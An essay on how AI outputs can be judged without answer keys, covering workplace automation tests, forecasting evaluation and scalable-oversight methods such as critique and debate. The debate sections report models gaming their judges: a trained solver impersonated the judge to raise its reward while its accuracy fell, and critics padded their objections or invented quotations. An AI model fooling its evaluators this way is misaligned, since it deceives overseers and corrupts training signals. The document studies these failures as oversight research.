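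In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% does not mean the models are 65% of the way to that point, because they may have met the easier items. If a human had submitted any of the work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for revisions.

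Mantell and Stewart report that the leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and fell short on open-ended work such as designing informative experiments and interpreting results. One failure combined a poor decision with an inference error. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A checker could have confirmed the 22% from the logs without noticing that it didn't measure the models' abilities.

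In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still put too much information on its chart. A human designer's chart was clean and simple. A chart can be cluttered even if all its numbers are correct.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a further round of tests in November on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, using real tasks from Epoch's work. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of its index of benchmark results.

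That result is less damning than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If testers drop tasks once models master them, the remaining tasks will always make models look unready. The result also reflects one employer's standard, and another employer might have accepted some of the same work.

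Results from benchmarks that compare models with paid professionals vary widely with the tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval while the economic effects of AI remained muted. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that GDPval's tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. In such tasks, somebody has already made many of the judgement calls by deciding what the worker should produce and from which files.

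The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects, including architecture, video and 3D design, and human evaluators decide whether its work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a best rate of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the benchmark came out. Part of the contrast with GDPval must come from the kinds of files involved, since a model that reasons well may still be bad at editing video. Whether AI is "as good as a professional" also depends on which professional tasks people choose to count.

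### Correct proofs of disputed value

In mathematics, a proof checker can settle whether a result is correct, so the dispute about its value is unusually clear. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. They see solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

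Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, made a similar point about the Leiden Declaration, an earlier statement on AI and mathematics. In a Leiden University article (2026), he described the goal of mathematical research as "human understanding of mathematics".

Someone who only needs the result may reasonably disagree. A faster algorithm saves an airline money whether or not anyone can explain why it works. Mathematicians reply that the ideas in a proof often help with the next problem, so a correct proof that nobody can follow is worth less even to people who care only about results. Evidence could settle this practical question over the years, as it becomes clear whether people learn from AI-generated proofs and build on them, but it couldn't settle whether understanding is worth having for its own sake.

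A proof checker tests only whether a proof is valid, so it gives the same reward to a proof that explains a subject and to one that no human can read.

### Learning from expert grades

There is a case for more optimism, because people learn judgement from examples and corrections, and few senior editors or engineers could write down all the rules they follow. A model trained on enough expert grades might learn the same way, without anyone writing a checklist. It might even be more reliable than the experts it learned from. If their mistakes are partly random, those mistakes will tend to cancel out over thousands of grades, and fatigue won't affect the model's grading.

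The agreement figures give this view some support. HealthBench's model judge did about as well as physicians, and GDPval's automated judge came within five points of the agreement between experts. But a judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose every verdict in GDPval were either "better" or "worse", and a judge always gave the verdict that most experts would give. If two experts agree 71% of the time, that judge would agree with a single expert between 71% and 82% of the time. It would reach 82% if all the tasks were equally divisive, and only 71% if experts were unanimous on some tasks and evenly split on the rest. The automated judge's 66% is below this range, so its verdicts could still match experts' preferences more closely.

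More recent models have probably closed some of that gap. A developer who used one to grade reports would still need new grades from experts to find out where the model's grades differ. Expert grades are expensive because judging a long piece of work properly can take hours. One way to reduce the cost is to ask people to grade attempts at a task they have just completed, while they still remember the difficult decisions.

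Training a model on engineers' grades handles inconsistent grading much better than it handles differences in values. If half the engineers put property first and half put evacuation first, a model trained on their pooled grades would learn a compromise that may match nobody's view. It would be more useful to train the model to predict how engineers with particular priorities would grade a memo. The council could then see from the predictions that the memo is good advice if protecting houses is the priority and poor advice if getting people out is. The council would still have to decide which should come first.

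## Forecasts and long-run consequences

The flood memo predicts that the barrier will pay for itself in 30 years. A forecast's resolution is the event or observation that settles it. Researchers can measure forecasters' accuracy well on questions that resolve within a few months, and the best AI systems now do about as well on these as the best people. Researchers know much less about forecasts that span decades.

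### Scoring forecasts that resolve

One outcome rarely shows whether a forecast was good. If a forecaster gives a flood a 70% chance and no flood comes, 70% may still have been the right number. Researchers therefore average over many questions, usually with the Brier score. If p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

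Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that a flood has a 70% chance:

| Stated probability | Score if it floods | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

In general, a forecaster who believes the probability is q and states p expects a score of

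q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can change only the second term, which is zero when p equals q. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% doesn't have this property, because answers of 70% and 100% would get the same score.

The same formula shows why evaluators need so many questions. Stating 80% for events that happen 70% of the time adds only 0.01 to the expected score, while the score on any one question is either 0.04 or 0.64. To find out whether a forecaster's "80%" events really happen 80% of the time, an evaluator needs roughly

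n = ((1.96√(a(1 − a)) + 0.84√(b(1 − b))) ÷ (a − b))²

resolved cases, where a is the rate the test assumes and b is the rate it should be able to detect. The constants allow a 5% risk of a false alarm, counting errors in both directions, and give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.7, n is 137. With the two rates swapped, it is 153. So it takes about 150 resolved cases to tell a forecaster whose 80% events happen 80% of the time from one whose 80% events happen 70% of the time. All 150 have to be forecasts of 80%, so a forecaster who uses the whole scale needs many more in total.

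The cases also have to be independent. If the correlation between any two outcomes is only 0.05, then 150 questions are worth about 18 independent ones, by the formula given earlier for overlapping sources.

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, but calibration alone doesn't make their forecasts useful. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a papal election. A forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about who is more likely to be elected. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is worse calibrated but much more informative, and in this case also gets a better total Brier score (0.85 against 0.99, where lower is better).

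### AI forecasters against people

In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The Cup is a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, open to both people and AI systems.

One win could be luck, since a season has only about fifty questions, far fewer than 150, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026). But *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that several AI systems did well that season, holding five of the top ten places on 20 August. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but had written only a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

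*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a more direct comparison, in which a team of the ten best bots faced a team of ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August 2026. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability they gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. A negative score means the professionals did better.

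| Round | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is 0.3%.

The summer gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935), but this doesn't prove that the teams are equal. A gap of 0.26 with that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a 6.5-point professional lead to a 6-point bot lead. The 20-point deficit in 2025 is far outside that range, so the improvement is real.

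The result applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Individual professionals also took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the July 2026 results in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on prediction-platform questions, which often concern one-off events.

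The superforecasters had last answered in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate from their old scores to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this, and adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. But the institute itself warns that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

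A harder problem for the claim of parity is that entrants could see a recent market price for each question taken from a prediction platform. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse on these questions than if they had submitted the price unchanged. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

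ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the search tools of the best entries, scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored about 71. Nearly all of the models' apparent skill therefore came from forecasts that traders had already made.

All of these results cover short periods. A Cup season lasts about four months, and the current one runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus. ForecastBench includes questions with longer horizons but can't score them until they resolve. Of the 90 market questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024, only 57 had resolved by August 2026.

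### Testing on past events

Waiting for outcomes slows down testing and is an even bigger obstacle to training on them. Researchers therefore often run backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened as if from an earlier date. A backtest is fair only if the model has no information about what happened after that date, and Paleka and colleagues found several ways for that information to leak in.

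The choice of questions for a backtest can reveal their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher includes the question in a 2025 backtest because it has resolved. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues counted at least 10% of the questions in one dataset as trivial to answer for this kind of reason.

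Search tools can also leak later information, even when restricted to old pages. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned articles about American electoral procedure, although the date had no special link to politics until the Capitol riot of 2021. Some of the pages did date from before 2020, but the search engine ranked them using later data.

The usual test for memorised answers compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. A much better score on earlier events suggests memorisation. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, ran a version of this test on five leading models using only questions that resolved after their cutoffs. None of the models could have memorised an answer, yet four of the five did better on the earlier questions. A model's training data is legitimately more informative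 about events close to its cutoff, just as someone who stopped reading the news in June would forecast July better than December. Zhang and Stadie prove that this effect can't be distinguished from leakage using only forecasts and outcomes.

Even a faint memory of the outcome can improve a model's score a lot. Suppose a model without leaked information would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. Its Brier score is 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, a 75% reduction in error. In general, a memory that moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a fraction w(2 − w) of the error.

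Zhang and Stadie measure leakage by looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the training cutoff, or by comparing the model with another whose training data ended earlier. They found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that had looked suspicious under the usual comparison, though the test could have missed small leaks.

Live contests avoid leaked answers but can still reward gamblers. If 100 policy questions all depend on the same evenly balanced election, an honest forecaster answers 50% to each and scores 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler picks a winner and answers every question with certainty, scoring a perfect 0 half the time and the worst possible score, 1, otherwise. The gambler's average is 0.5, twice as bad as the honest forecaster's, but if ten gamblers pick independently, one will almost always finish first. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters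 over several separate periods, since a gambler is unlikely to win repeatedly.

### Decisions that come before the outcome

The council will vote this year, but the barrier's payback won't be known until the 2050s. A track record for such forecasts would also take a long time to build. A forecaster or model that made five 30-year forecasts a year would need 30 years to make 150, and the last ones would take another 30 to resolve. By then the forecaster would have retired or the model would be out of use.

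Comparable cases are scarce too. A central bank sets interest rates several times a year, so people who forecast its decisions get regular feedback. Few flood barriers have 30 years of good records on a river like the council's, and the climate has changed since the older ones opened. Informed engineers could disagree about which of them are similar enough to count.

Even in the 2050s, the council will see only one of the two outcomes it needs to compare. The barrier's saving is the flood damage that would have happened without it minus the damage that happened with it. Suppose the town builds the barrier and suffers $9 million of flood damage over 30 years. The barrier has paid back its $12 million cost only if the damage without it would have been at least $21 million, and nobody will be able to observe that damage. If the council raises the road instead, it will never learn how much damage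 the town would have suffered with the barrier.

Forecasters can address this with conditional questions, such as how much damage to expect if the town builds the barrier and how much if it doesn't. Only one of the two forecasts will resolve. Alexander explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that even an accurate pair of conditional forecasts may not measure cause and effect. If towns tend to build barriers when they expect severe floods, damage may be higher in towns with barriers even though every barrier reduces it.

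One way around this is to also ask about many background conditions, such as whether the decade is wet and whether new houses go up by the river. The forecaster can then compare building with not building while holding those conditions fixed. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but manageable for an AI system. The comparison still goes wrong if the list omits something that affects both the decision and the damage. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but knows of no study of how well it works.

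AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Alexander wrote. The institute now uses *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch both versions play out. This lets them see what would have happened under the other option, which is impossible with real decisions. Towns are harder to forecast than games, but Alexander argues that the difference in difficulty between ordinary and causal questions might be similar in both.

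### The record of long-range forecasts

Many forecasts made decades ago have now come due, so they could in principle show how well people predict that far ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looked for forecasts that covered ten years or more and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them about whether long-range forecasting works. Many were too vague to judge, forecasters had rarely given probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline for comparison, such as the assumption that nothing would change.

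In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock and colleagues examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. The experts had given probabilities for which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, even in the short run. Accuracy declined over longer periods, and it declined faster for borders.

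This is some of the best evidence that people can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but it covers subjects that the team chose because they change slowly. Good Brier scores are easy to get on rare events. If 2% of countries acquire nuclear weapons, someone who answers 2% for every country will score about 0.02 without knowing anything about them. The results also depend on very few events. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the results for hypothetical histories and found that an Iranian bomb before 2022 would have increased the experts' advantage, while a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

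The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), raises a deeper problem about distant effects. Almost any act changes the far future in unpredictable ways, for instance by changing who meets whom and which children are born. Greaves thinks we can often ignore such effects, because we have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones. Cases are harder when we have real reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. A barrier might let a town prosper for a century, or it might keep thousands of people in a place that the sea will eventually take. If nobody can say how likely each outcome is, the council can't tell which option has the better expected consequences. One reply is that the council must choose anyway, so it should use its best guess at the probabilities. But a different and equally reasonable guess could reverse the decision.

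### Substitutes for an outcome

When the outcome will not be known in time, an evaluator can compare a forecast with related forecasts by the same forecaster, other people's forecasts, or early results.

Related forecasts have to fit together. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the barrier pays for itself within 30 years and a 50% chance that it does so within 40. These can't both be right, because a barrier that pays off within 30 years has also paid off within 40. Changing both answers to 55% would improve the combined Brier score whatever happens:

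| When the barrier pays for itself | Score for 60% and 50% | Score for 55% and 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 years | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| Between 30 and 40 years | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Later or never | 0.610 | 0.605 |

A judge can prove that a pair of contradictory forecasts is flawed before either question resolves. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) automates this check. A program generates related questions and measures how much a trader could earn without risk by betting against the model's contradictory answers. Models with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved.

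Using consistency to judge accuracy assumes that the faults which cause contradictions also cause errors. But wrong forecasts can be consistent with each other. A model that gave the barrier a 90% chance of paying off within 30 years and a 95% chance within 40 would pass a consistency check, even if it had based both forecasts on the dry decade. Consistency checks have the same limit when judges apply them to other kinds of claims.

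Reciprocal scoring compares a forecast with other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. Each forecaster predicts the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters and is scored on how close the prediction comes. Karger, Monrad and colleagues introduced the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). On questions that resolved, forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as those scored on outcomes.

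The method relies on the other group being roughly right, so that the best way to predict its answer is to work out the true one. A forecaster who knows something the others don't can score worse by answering honestly. Suppose an engineer has found out about the dry decade and gives the barrier a 20% chance of proving worthwhile, but expects the others to say 60%. The engineer will get a better score by answering 60%.

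A forecaster's score under reciprocal scoring also depends on which group's forecasts are used for comparison. A 2022 tournament on existential risks used this method for some of its long-range questions. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%, so a forecast close to one group's median would have differed from the other's by a factor of about eight.

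Early results can also be used to estimate the final outcome. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Athey, Chetty and colleagues tested this with nine years of data from a job training programme in California. They used employment in the first year and a half to estimate the programme's average effect on employment over all nine years, and came close to the true figure.

Early results can reliably predict a programme's long-run outcome only if the programme affects that outcome solely through them, and if the link between the two is the same as in the data used to estimate it. A medical trial shows how such predictions can fail when these conditions aren't met. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The drugs did so, but killed some patients in another way. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported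 in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients who took one of two such drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo.

The flood barrier could fail similarly. Suppose the council finds that flood damage halved in the barrier's first five years. Five dry years would produce the same result. Even if the barrier did cause the fall, it might encourage people to build houses behind it, especially in the towns where the early figures looked best. A flood that eventually overtopped the barrier would then do far more damage than before.

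### From months to decades

Some of the skills that help people win short-range forecasting contests should also help with longer-range questions. Good forecasters start from how often similar things have happened, avoid claiming certainty, and keep related probabilities consistent. Tetlock and colleagues also found that accuracy lasted longer in subjects where specialists had a short-run advantage, which suggests that some skill carries over to longer-range forecasts within a subject.

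Other short-range skills are of little use over decades. A forecaster can do well on next month's interest rate by following the news and the markets. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system did about as well as the market on American interest rate decisions, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. There is no market price for flood damage in 2056. ForecastBench's baseline models did little better than guessing when they had no market price to start from, although systems with good search tools would probably do better.

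Changes in a subject can make good forecasters wrong even over short periods. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. An event with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so a single miss proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. Most subjects could change as much over 30 years as AI research recently has in one or two.

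Others who have worked on forecasting are similarly cautious. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) calls even excellent forecasters an "imperfect fit for long-term questions". Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that in Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out.

The council could still get some use from a good short-range forecaster by splitting the payback forecast into parts. Whether the barrier will open on time and within budget only requires a forecast for the next few years, and there are many comparable construction projects. Rainfall has long records, although a changing climate makes them less reliable. The number of houses behind the barrier in 2050 is much harder to predict. A memo with a separate probability for each part would let the council see which parts have a track record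 behind them.

Direct evidence on longer forecasts will arrive slowly. When Karger and colleagues launched ForecastBench in 2024, it included some questions about outcomes three, five and ten years ahead. The superforecasters' three-year forecasts can be checked in July 2027 and their ten-year forecasts in 2034.

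## Judging by critique, debate and consistency

Other models may still be able to help a judge who has no answer key, transcript or outcome to consult. One model can point to a suspected flaw in another's work, two models can argue for opposite answers, or the judge can ask the same question in several ways and compare the answers. Researchers have mostly tested these procedures on maths, code and multiple-choice questions. The researchers know the right answers but hide them from the judge, so they can count the judge's mistakes. Nobody yet knows how well the results apply to something like the flood memo.

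### Reading the model's own explanation

The easiest way to judge a model's answer is to read its explanation. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Nineteen undergraduates judged answers to competition maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. Each student judged only eight answers of each kind, so the small drop may be due to chance, but the explanations are unlikely to have helped much.

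Three model judges improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they received the explanation, but they reached 85.0% without it when they could reason briefly first. The explanation seems to have saved them the work of solving the problem.

For larger comparisons, Zhu and colleagues used models as judges. They sorted answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the judge had assessed it correctly without the explanation. The score is the judge's average accuracy over the four groups once it has the explanation, so a judge that accepts every answer gets 50%, however good the answering model is.

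Across seven models, the most accurate tended to score among the lowest, mainly because judges accepted more of their wrong answers. Training on human preferences had a similar effect on a small model, Tulu 3.1. Before that training, its explanations let judges catch 71.7% of the wrong answers to school maths problems that they had accepted without an explanation, compared with 60.2% afterwards. Part of the drop may simply be because the mistakes a better model still makes are probably subtler.

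### Critique

An explanation comes from the model that wants its answer accepted, so it rarely draws attention to a mistake. A critic has the opposite job:

1. The critic receives the question and the answer.
2. It quotes a passage it suspects and describes the flaw.
3. The judge checks that flaw, without having to search the whole answer, and then grades the answer.

OpenAI tried this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and record their changes (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They then had the contractors rate critiques of the altered code, and trained the model to write critiques more like the highly rated ones.

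CriticGPT found more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who had about five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent 50 minutes on each piece. On code with natural errors, contractors preferred its critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. It also criticised answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters who saw no critique gave substantially lower ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers where it had reported a problem.

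CriticGPT's main weakness was false alarms. It invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, and critiques with more complaints included more real bugs and more imaginary ones. People who edited its critiques removed some of the false complaints and produced more thorough reviews than people working alone.

### When a critique helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. For comparison, the judge also judged answers that the solver defended without a critic, a setup called consultancy.

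The team tried five pairs of models. In three of them, the critic raised the judge's average F1 score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy, although the gain for one pair fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

Elasky and colleagues found that in the successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. One of the unsuccessful judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% with a critic, because it mostly summarised the critic's opinion. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

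Software can also help a human judge decide where to look. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that draws a map of how the steps in a model's reasoning depend on each other. It flags suspect steps, using web searches to check facts and a solver to check logic, and leaves the verdict to the user. It also flags a step when sources conflict or the search finds none, so the user has to sort out the false alarms.

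### Training a critic to win

A critic rewarded for persuading the judge may learn to mislead it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to play both solver and critic on maths problems. A weaker model, fixed during training, judged each solution eight times. If it accepted the solution six of those times, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

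When the solver trained without a critic, it learned to fool the judge. Before training was a third complete, about 90% of its solutions included remarks that impersonated the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak. Accuracy reached 77.3% when the solver trained on the correct answers themselves.

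This worked only because the team limited how much the critic could write. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The team thinks this is the likely outcome unless developers restrict the players. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question.

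### Debate

Debate gives both sides a chance to reply. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the procedure:

1. Two models defend different answers to a question.
2. They take turns making short statements, and each can attack what the other has said.
3. A human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and the winner earns the reward.

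The hope behind debate is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. If so, the best way to win is to tell the truth, and the judge can reward good answers to questions that are too hard to evaluate directly.

Whether debate helps seems to depend on what the judge lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and model judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote the story, so debate partly served to retrieve evidence, and a judge who can read the document has less to gain from it.

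The judge of the flood memo can open all three reports, so is more likely to lack skill than information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a 2024 study also led by Kenton, included tasks of this kind, such as maths and coding. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky and colleagues let their solver and critic continue with rebuttals, but where the critic's opening statement had helped, the judge gave the same verdict without the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. In the training experiment, a rebuttal round helped only the deliberately weakened judge.

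People may benefit more from debate than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read the debate, while it went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard from only one side. Guessing would get 50%, so people who read the debate still ended up only somewhat more accurate than chance.

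Accuracy rose further, to 65.3%, when small groups voted after the debate and confident members' votes counted for more. Discussing the question after the debate added nothing.

The results for model judges were mixed. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (which may be chance), and three other models showed no clear change. All these judges started out far more accurate than the people, so they had less room to improve.

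### Persuasion without new facts

Debaters can also influence a judge through style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models debate who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a common bias, for instance by adding jargon, length or a logical fallacy, while keeping the story's facts the same.

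The rewriting moved the verdicts of 369 human judges 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The team had kept only rewrites that moved at least one of six model judges towards that side and none away from it, so ordinary rhetoric would probably have less effect. But a debater trained to win would also search for rewrites that work.

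Debates about judgement calls have no correct side. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models debated subjective questions, so the researchers could measure persuasion but not accuracy. Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. If two models debated whether the council should prioritise property or evacuation time, the verdict might therefore lean towards the models' own values.

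### Arguments too long to check

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano found a more basic problem when they ran physics debates between people. A dishonest debater can often build what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater can find.

A small version of one of their examples uses the number 8,633. It isn't prime, because it equals 89 × 97. Quick tests can show that a number has factors without finding them, so suppose both debaters know it isn't prime but neither knows the factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime and gives two reasons:

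- It has no factor from 2 to 46.
- It has no factor from 47 to 92.

(A number that isn't prime always has a factor no bigger than its square root, which here is about 92.9.) The honest debater knows that one of the reasons is false but doesn't know which one. If the debate turns to the first reason, the judge will find it true.

With a number this small, the debaters could try every possible factor. Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. Each time the honest debater picks a range to challenge, the opponent can split it again. After ten splits there are 1,024 ranges, so a blind guess has about a 0.1% chance of picking a particular one.

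The judge can't distrust every long argument with no visible error, because honest arguments can be long too. A dishonest opponent can claim that a sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and nearly every step the judge checks will turn out to be right whether the argument is sound or flawed. Barnes and Christiano think people could learn to recognise the trick with prime numbers, but they found no similar warning sign in the physics debates. An experienced physicist may know that an answer is wrong without being able to show a layperson which step fails.

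### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that an honest opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. In simplified form:

1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too low or too high.
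4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge.

Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover bets that a probability is too low, it earns 1 minus the probability when the subclaim is true and loses the probability when it is false. On average, it earns

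0.9 × (1 − 0.9) − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The opposite bet also has an average payoff of zero. The prover can profit only if it knows something that the estimator's probabilities leave out, so it gains nothing by hiding a flaw from both sides.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the full protocol, an honest prover with a suitable argument can expect a positive reward against any estimator. They also prove that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low without vastly more computation than the prover. The extra computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so the splits have to be small.

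A "suitable" argument has to meet two conditions. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most

ρ × ε

where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. The paper's example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. Overturning that majority takes a quarter of the supporting studies, which gives ρ = 4. A 1% doubt about each study then means at most a 4% doubt about the majority. For an argument with 20 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 20, and the same 1% could become 20%.

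Fragile arguments lose even when they are correct, because the protocol can't distinguish them from false ones. Fragility also shrinks the honest prover's guaranteed average reward, which is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the splitting. With d = 3, that is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/160,000 for the 20-step chain. A reward that small would be hard to notice among the random variation of training.

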